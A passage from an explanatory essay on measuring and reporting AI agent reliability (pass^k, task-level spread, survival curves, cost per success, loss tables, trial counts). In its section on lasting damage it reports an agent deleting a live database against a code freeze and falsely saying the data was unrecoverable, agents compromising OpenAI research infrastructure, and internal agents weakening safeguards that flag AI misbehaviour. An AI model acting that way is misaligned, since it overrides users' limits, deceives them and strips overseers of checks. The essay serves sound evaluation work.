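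Nobody has separated these explanations by giving the same agent the same tasks under both sets of conditions. Until someone does, a ratio of 33 is a reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a forecast for one's own work, but it can't be used to convert one horizon into the other. The ratio also doesn't measure a gap between ensemble and time averages, since both horizons average over many separate tasks.

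### Records that follow users

Finding out whether an average hides what individual users experience would require data on each user's successes and failures over many runs. No public dataset appears to provide this. OpenAI's success rates combine results from many researchers, and the September charts leave out any point with fewer than 50 users.

An average over tasks also gives more weight to heavy users. At OpenAI, researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of AI a day in October, nearly ten times the median of $2,400. If one researcher delegates ten tasks a day and succeeds with 60% of them, while nine colleagues delegate one task each and succeed with 30%, the success rate across all tasks is 46%, but the typical researcher's is 30%. Heavy users could instead have lower success rates than their colleagues, if they delegate more carelessly.

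Anthropic's records come closer to what is needed, because in Claude Code, its own coding agent, the company can link a user's requests across sessions. In the data from its programming interface, which other companies use to build agents, it can examine only single actions. Its published comparison of new and experienced users covers how often they interrupt the agent, but not how often they succeed.

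Even that comparison doesn't show that individual users changed. It groups turns by how long the user has had an account, and users who give up early never reach the experienced group. If half of new users interrupted 1% of turns and soon quit, while the other half interrupted 9% and stayed, the rate would rise from 5% to 9%, as it does in Anthropic's data, even though nobody had changed their habits. A success rate grouped the same way could rise just because users with hard tasks had left.

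Run length is also a poor measure of reliability. In a passage that Ftrain quotes, Anthropic reports that only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasts longer than about 42 minutes. It warns against comparing this with METR's horizons, which are measured in human working time. A turn also ends whenever the agent asks a question or the user interrupts.

A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 each. That is far too few to calculate a success rate for each person, but two outcomes per user would be enough to measure how much success rates vary across users. In the office example, where one user in five works only with spreadsheets, the first two runs would both fail for about 3% of users. If everyone had the same 90% success rate, that would happen to only 1%. A company could publish the proportion of users whose first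 two runs failed without revealing anything about an individual customer.

Outsiders who gain access to such records can't always publish what they find. METR examined internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors.

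### When damage lasts

Success rates also don't measure how much damage a failure does. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders called SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. By his account, the agent deleted the application's live database during a "code freeze", after he had told it not to change anything. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback function and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating the databases that agents use for development from the live ones.

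The records survived because an older copy existed, not because the agent was reliable. In terms of the earlier example of a stake that carries over, that copy turned a nearly total loss into some lost time. The agent's false statement was a separate danger because a user who believed it might have abandoned recoverable data.

Damage can also spread well beyond the person who started the run. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the service that ran its training environments, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The shutdown also affected researchers whose tasks had gone well, so pooling results among colleagues would have offered little protection.

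Some damage makes later failures harder to notice. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Such a run may destroy nothing directly but still increase the expected harm from every later run until someone repairs the safeguards.

Errors can also carry over between pieces of work in milder ways. The day after OpenAI released a collection of AI-written mathematics in October 2026, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others the same day. The mistake did little harm because OpenAI found it quickly and could withdraw the manuscripts.

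These cases show how the effects of a failure can continue after a run ends, but not how often this happens, because nobody has counted the comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. A user's own good record isn't much reassurance either. After 100 runs without a serious loss, she can rule out, with 95% confidence, only loss rates above about 3% per run.

### How users beat the average

Users can raise their success rate by choosing which tasks to delegate. A researcher at OpenAI who delegates only the monitoring of training runs can expect a success rate of about 79%. Suppose she has ten monitoring tasks and ten serving-code tasks. Delegating all 20 yields about 10.4 successes and 9.6 failures, while delegating only the monitoring yields about 7.9 successes and 2.1 failures. Her success rate rises from 52% to 79%, but she gets about a quarter less finished work from the agent.

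Whether the extra failures are worth accepting depends on what they cost. If a task would take her T hours, and handing it over and checking the result takes c hours, she saves time on average when

p × T > c,

where p is the agent's chance of success. This assumes that she recognises failures and that they leave no damage. For a six-hour task with half an hour of checking, p needs to exceed only about 8%. At October's rate of 35%, she would spend an average of 4.4 hours per task instead of six, including the time to do the failed ones herself. If each failure also caused ten hours of repair work, the average would be 10.9 hours and she would do better without the agent.

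Researchers may value agents despite their frequent failures because those failures do little harm. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up to keep access to frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. In the same period, the agents failed to finish more than half of 2–4 hour tasks without help.

Retrying helps less than it would if attempts were independent, because an agent tends to fail the same tasks again. In the repeated business tasks described earlier, GPT-6 Astra passed 58.3% of runs. Astra has only about a 9% chance of passing a task it has failed once, so a second attempt after each failure would raise its success rate to about 62%. If the second attempt were as likely to succeed as the first, the rate would rise to 82.6%. For Kimi K3, whose failures are more random, a second attempt would raise the success rate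 from 57% to about 70%. These estimates assume that the user notices the failure and can restore the starting conditions.

A check does the most good just before an action the user can't undo. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic where Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. If the repair had been wrong, the engineer could have rejected it before it changed the live system. Such a check helps only if the engineer can recognise a bad repair, and it requires her attention each time. Someone who runs several agents at once, as most OpenAI researchers now do, has less attention for each.

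## What an evaluation report should state

The most useful summary of an agent's test runs depends on how the reader plans to use the agent. Someone comparing two models needs a different figure from someone who will give the agent the same task every Monday, or give it access to a company's only database.

| What the user wants to know | Statistic | What the tester has to record |
|---|---|---|
| How many of my separate tasks will succeed? | Benchmark average | Whether each run passed |
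| Will a task of this length succeed? | Success by task length | How long each task takes a person |
| Do failures keep hitting the same tasks? | Spread across tasks | Several runs of each task |
| Will one task succeed every time? | pass^k | Several runs of each task |
| How far will a run get before it fails? | Survival curve | The step of the first failure, and any limit that stopped a run |
| How much harm could a run do? | Size and reversibility of losses | The state in which each run left its environment |
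| What will a finished task cost me? | Cost per success | Spending on every run, including failures |
| What will become of the thing I entrust to the agent? | Growth rate over time | The value of the stake after each run |

An evaluation report should state success rates by task length and survival curves, which show how errors compound within a task. It should also state the spread of success rates across tasks, which shows how far a user's long-run success rate may lie from the average. If a user's stake carries over from one run to the next, the report should include its growth rate over time, because only that measure describes how the stake changes.

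### The case for a single average

A firm can use a pass rate to forecast its successes without a theory of how errors arise, how long tasks are or how much harm failures do. Because expected values add, it can multiply the pass rate by its number of tasks, if they are like those in the test. At a pass rate of 70%, a firm with 10,000 such tasks should expect 7,000 successes. If the tasks are independent, chance will rarely move the total by more than 90 in either direction. The firm has little reason to care which tasks failed, as long as the failures do no further damage.

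The average is steadier than most of the alternatives. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested agents in simulated office workspaces with five runs per task. A task's mean score differed by 0.16 on average between a 30-run pilot and the main experiment, and six of 40 tasks differed by more than 0.3, but the overall ranking of the setups stayed stable. A single agreed number also makes it harder for a company to pick the statistic that makes its model look best.

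Even a simple benchmark score requires repeated runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results for twelve configurations of coding agents, each run ten times on the same 500 tasks. Each configuration's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. An improvement from 31% to 33% may therefore be luck if each score comes from a single run.

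An average over several runs, with an accurate margin of error, may be enough for a public ranking or for the firm with 10,000 tasks. It can still mislead a buyer who has one recurring task. In the business tasks described earlier, GPT-5.4 beat GPT-6 Astra by seven points on average, but Astra passed all 20 runs on nearly twice as many tasks.

### Separate measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that testers should measure reliability separately from the success rate, as engineers do in aviation and nuclear power. They divide reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether repeated runs give similar results, and robustness is whether the agent still works with faulty tools or reworded instructions. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence predicts its results well, and safety is how much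 harm it does when it breaks a rule.

They split these dimensions into twelve metrics and applied them to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 web-research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, five times each. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. Over that period, success rates rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently.

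Recent models' stated confidence matched their success rate more closely, but on the web-research tasks it became no better at predicting which tasks they would pass. An agent that passes 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a user decide which answers to check, because they are the same for right and wrong answers.

An obvious objection is that capable agents will be reliable anyway, so the extra metrics are redundant. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that never fails. Below that level, two agents with the same average can behave very differently. Mustahsan (2025), in *Randomness in AI Benchmarks*, gives an example of two agents that are both right 73% of the time. They differ in their intraclass correlation, the share of all variation that comes from differences between tasks. For results marked pass or fail, it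 is

ρ = Var(p_i) / [p(1 − p)],

where p_i is the success rate on task i and p is the average. One agent has a ρ of 0.66 and the other 0.30. Because pass^2 equals p² + ρp(1 − p), the first agent would pass the same task twice 66% of the time and the second 59%. The gap widens with more repetitions if the tasks' success rates are spread in similar ways.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend pass^k, the share of tasks an agent passes in all k runs, as a "pessimistic bound" on performance. One of their agents passed 34.4% of runs on average and passed 15.5% of tasks in all five runs. The 15.5% figure is pessimistic only for someone who repeats the same task, because the agent's chance of passing five different tasks picked at random is 0.5%.

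Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes as the average of (2p_i − 1)² over all tasks, where p_i is the agent's success rate on task i. A task scores 1 if the agent always or never succeeds at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. An agent that fails every task every time therefore gets a perfect score, so the figure means little without the success rate. Their overall reliability score is also an average, with equal weights for consistency, robustness and predictability, a choice they acknowledge is subjective.

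They leave safety out of that overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. But their safety score partly hides rare disasters too, because it is 1 minus the frequency of violations times their mean severity. An agent that commits a grave violation (severity 1) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks. A table showing how often losses of each size occurred would distinguish the two agents.

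*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a profile instead of a combined score for each agent a bank deploys. The profile makes a limited, falsifiable claim that the agent functions reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. It covers the whole deployed system, including the model version, tools and access rights. It has an expiry date and lists changes that would invalidate it sooner.

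The profile also has floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions that good average performance can't offset. An agent that failed a floor on unauthorised payments would get no profile, however well it did otherwise. Hsu and colleagues test the claim that a person approves the agent's actions. If reviewers' logs show that they approve everything by reflex, the profile must list the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

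This approach suits a bank deciding whether to give an agent access to its payment system. It is less useful for comparing products, because each bank tests its own agent in its own environment. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose a separate benchmark in a shared environment for comparisons.

Official guidance on testing agents is still incomplete. In July, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government institutes that evaluate AI, published a best-practice document that leaves the problems specific to testing agents to other sources. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged the US standards agency to ask for variation between runs, worst outcomes and the severity of failures. It also recommended that reports distinguish agents that assist a person from those that act alone, since a 90% success rate may be fine for an assistant but unacceptable for an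 agent acting alone.

### How many tasks a reliability claim needs

A floor is only as good as the number of trials behind it. If an agent fails each independent trial with probability q, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − q)^n. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, every q that would make this probability less than 5%. The borderline case is

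(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q.

After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n. The table gives the number of trials needed to show a given reliability with 95% confidence.

| Reliability | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

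These trial counts are minimums. An agent with a true reliability of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure, so a tester who wants to confirm that such an agent is more than 99% reliable should plan for more trials.

Thomas Kwa of METR gives a similar number for time horizons, estimating that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. Without that diversity, the test could miss the kind of task on which the agent would fail in real use. Kwa also notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. By comparison, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4% on a recent Google DeepMind exam that measures how often models get easy questions right every time.

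The marking has to be more reliable than the agent. If 2% of the tasks are broken, no agent can score above about 98%, and Kwa points out that every model's 99% horizon would then be measured as zero. An error rate of 0.5% still gives a 78% chance of at least one broken task among 300. Real benchmarks can have much higher error rates. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

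Most tests have too few tasks to measure still higher reliability. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell apart two curves that predict failure rates of around 0.01%. That estimate may be too low, since merely showing that a failure rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Repeating the same tasks is no substitute for running new ones. Suppose a tester runs 60 tasks five times each and sees no failures. Treating the 300 runs as independent would put the failure rate below 1%. But agents tend to pass or fail a given task consistently, so the runs may provide little more information than 60 independent trials, and 60 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 5%. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) therefore bases its margins of error on its 15 tasks, not on the five runs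 of each.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10 and sometimes solved 35. In sessions of 512 runs, it passed about 19.5%. The usual formula for 512 independent runs gives a standard error of 1.75 percentage points. If someone reran the same tasks, the standard error would be only 1.0 points, because most results would repeat. For a new set of 128 similar tasks, the same data imply a standard error of about 3 points, which is the figure a user with new tasks needs.

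If a user will only ever give the agent one task, repeated runs of that task are the right evidence, and the rest of the benchmark hardly matters. Showing that the agent completes the task 99% of the time takes 299 successful runs.

### Runs that hit a limit

Many runs end because the agent runs out of steps, time or money, and testers disagree about how to count these runs. Suppose a tester starts 100 runs of a 30-step task. Ten fail within the first 20 steps. At step 20, a limit stops 30 runs that are still on track. Of the remaining 60, 12 fail later and 48 finish.

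Counting the stopped runs as failures gives a success rate of 48%, while leaving them out gives 48 of 70, or 69%. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients leave a trial early, and they use the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

S(h) = (1 − d_1/n_1) × (1 − d_2/n_2) × … × (1 − d_h/n_h).

Here n_j is the number of runs still under observation just before step j, and d_j is the number that fail at that step. Each run counts for as long as the tester can observe it. In the example, 90% of runs get past step 20 and 80% of those still under observation finish, so the estimate is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this method to compare how many steps different agents take before making a claim that ends the episode, with each episode limited to 20 steps.

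The estimate assumes that the stopped runs had the same prospects as those that continued. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues that this assumption is most plausible when the tester fixes the number of steps in advance. The paper counts malformed output as a failure because such output is a sign that the agent was struggling.

A spending limit is more likely to violate the assumption. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), the median failed run took in about 182,000 tokens (fragments of text that models process), compared with 82,000 for the median completed run. A token limit would therefore stop many runs that were already likely to fail, and the estimate of 72% would be too high.

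A user who will impose the same limit doesn't need the estimate, because for her a stopped run is a failure and the success rate is 48%. A report can serve users with other limits by plotting the share of tasks completed against the resources allowed, as *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) does.

A report should also explain how it treats runs that fail because of something outside the agent. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of 58 failed runs in one public collection ended when a model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. The harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Someone reading only the scores would have blamed the agents for bad answers.

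### The cost of a success

If a successful run costs c_s on average and a failed run costs c_f, dividing the total spending by the number of successes gives

cost per success = c_s + c_f × (1 − p)/p.

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* objects to averaging the costs of failed and successful runs together, because the result describes neither. It reports the cost of completed runs and the completion rate separately. The objection is fair for the average cost per run, but someone paying for finished work also pays for the failures. A report can address both concerns by publishing the completion rate (p) and the costs of successful and failed runs (c_s and c_f). *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) adds that a cost per solved task should be reported with the token budget and the rule for invalid runs.

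Retrying failed tasks can raise the cost per success. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) used recorded runs of a coding agent on 500 tasks to calculate what would happen if a user retried each failure from a clean start. With one attempt per task, the agent completed 59.7% of tasks at an average cost of $0.70 per completed task. Allowing up to four attempts raised completion to 70.0% and the average cost to $1.32. Each extra completion cost about $3 on the second attempt, $7 on the third and $10 on the fourth.

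Retries raise the cost per success because some tasks are harder than others. The agent tends to complete easy tasks early, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones. If every task had the same chance of success and every attempt cost the same, retries would leave the cost per success unchanged. Huang's calculation also assumes that the user can recognise a success and reset the environment after each failure.

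The agent with the lowest cost per success may not have the lowest cost per task it completes reliably. Li and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per success on their business tasks, at about 13 cents. They also divided each model's total cost by the number of tasks it passed in all 20 runs. By that measure, GPT-5.4 was cheapest at $6.80, and GPT-6 Astra was second at $7.45, though it ranked eighth by cost per success.

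None of these figures includes the damage a run may do. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a "risk-adjusted cost" that adds the severity of failures and the expense of recovery. This measure is closer to the full effect on a user, but one rare loss can dominate it, so a report should also list large losses separately.

### When to report a growth rate over time

A growth rate over time is meaningful if the user has a stake with a measurable value, each run starts with what the previous run left, and gains and losses are proportional to the stake. A trading account that reinvests its profits meets these conditions. A tester can estimate the account's growth rate from the geometric mean of the factors by which each run multiplies its value. Baumann and colleagues describe this mean as a valid estimator when gains multiply.

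In most other cases, a different figure is more useful:

- If every run starts afresh, nothing grows, and the success rate is enough.
- If gains and losses are fixed sums, the user needs the average gain per run and the chance of running out of money.
- If one failure can destroy the whole stake, the user needs the share of stakes that survive a stated number of runs.
- If nobody can put a price on the stake, as with many codebases, a tester can report whether old features still work and how much each new change costs.

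Even where the growth rate is meaningful, a short test can't measure it well. In the earlier example with factors of 1.1 and 0.3, the growth rate is about −0.035 per run, but the logarithm of the factor has a standard deviation of 0.39. A typical 95% interval would need about 490 runs to exclude zero, and with fewer, a tester may be unable to tell whether the stake grows or shrinks.

A report should also give the median outcome and a bad outcome for a stated period, because users plan for a limited number of runs. In the same example, the median user has 18% of her stake left after 50 runs, but about one user in eight has 0.4% or less.

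### A sample report

Suppose a tester gives a hypothetical agent 100 office tasks and runs each one five times. One hundred tasks is a realistic number. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that ShellBench, a test of everyday work, also has 100 tasks, and that even the leading models fail about four in ten.

The invented agent always solves 60 of the tasks, solves 20 half the time and never solves the other 20. Its benchmark average is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 70%. Its chance of solving a random task in all five runs is

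pass^5 = 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5^5 + 0.2 × 0 ≈ 61%,

and its chance of solving five different random tasks is 0.7^5, or 17%. Successful runs cost $0.60 each and failed ones $1.20.

| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Benchmark average | 70% |
| Probable range for new tasks of the same kind | 62% to 78% |
| One task succeeds five times out of five | 61% |
| Five different tasks all succeed | 17% |
| A task that succeeded once succeeds on the next run | 93% |
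| A task that failed once succeeds on the next run | 17% |
| Running cost per success, including failed runs | $1.11 |

The range is calculated from the variance between tasks, 0.16, and the average variance within a task, 0.05. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, the standard error is √[(0.16 + 0.05/5)/100], or 4.1 percentage points. More runs of the same tasks could not reduce it below 4 points. Running 500 different tasks once each would have cost about the same and halved the error to 2 points, but it would not have measured whether the agent succeeds repeatedly at the same task.

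Each task also has a length, based on how long it takes a person. There are 25 tasks in each band.

| Task length | Average success | Five successes out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 92% | 88% |
| 15–60 minutes | 80% | 69% |
| 1–4 hours | 62% | 53% |
| 4–16 hours | 46% | 33% |

Interpolating between the last two rows puts the 50% time horizon at nearly six hours. A vendor could advertise this as a "six-hour agent", though it fails a fifth of tasks that take between 15 minutes and an hour. The success rates are also imprecise, and with only 25 tasks in the longest band, the rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 63%.

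The loss table covers all 500 runs, including those that passed. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) likewise flags cases where an agent repeats a write and it takes effect twice, even if the run passes.

| What the run left behind | Failed runs | Passed runs | Average repair cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unwanted change | 108 | 343 | None |
| A change the user can undo, such as an edited file with an older version | 33 | 5 | $15 |
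| A change that is hard to undo, such as a message to a customer | 8 | 2 | $200 |
| A permanent loss, such as a deleted record with no backup | 1 | 0 | $3,000 |

Adding the repairs raises the cost per success from $1.11 to about $17, and half of that comes from a single run. The test gives only a rough estimate of how often such a loss will happen, because one affected task in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%.

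To fill in such a table, a tester has to judge which actions a user could really undo. The twelve classes of action that Hsu and colleagues propose are a useful start, running from reading a file to moving money and creating further agents. Restoring a saved copy of the agent's own state may not be enough. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have sufficed in only 35 of the 95 failed runs they studied. In most of the others, the agent would have returned to the same faulty plan.

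Retrying each failed task once would raise this agent's completed tasks only from 70 to 75, at a running cost of $6.60 per extra completion. Each retry could also cause new damage.

A reader who skips the tables should still see something like this:

> Version 4.2 of this agent passed 70% of 500 runs on 100 office tasks, with no human help. On new tasks of the same kind, its success rate is probably between 62% and 78%. It passed 92% of runs on tasks that take a person under 15 minutes, but only 46% on tasks that take 4 to 16 hours. It is worth trying the agent on your own task before you rely on it, because the next run of the same task succeeds about 93% of the time after one success and about 17% of the time after one failure. If you give it five different tasks, it will complete all of them about one time in six. The agent made unwanted changes in 49 runs, including seven that passed.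 In one run it permanently deleted a record. The test was too small to show how often this happens, so it is safer to keep backups that the agent cannot reach. Every run started with a fresh copy of the data, so the results do not cover an agent that works on the same files for months. They also no longer apply if the model, its tools or its access rights change.

The last paragraph appears instead of a growth rate over time because no stake carried over between these runs. To measure a growth rate, a company would need a different test, in which the agent keeps working on the same records and the tester measures their value after every run.
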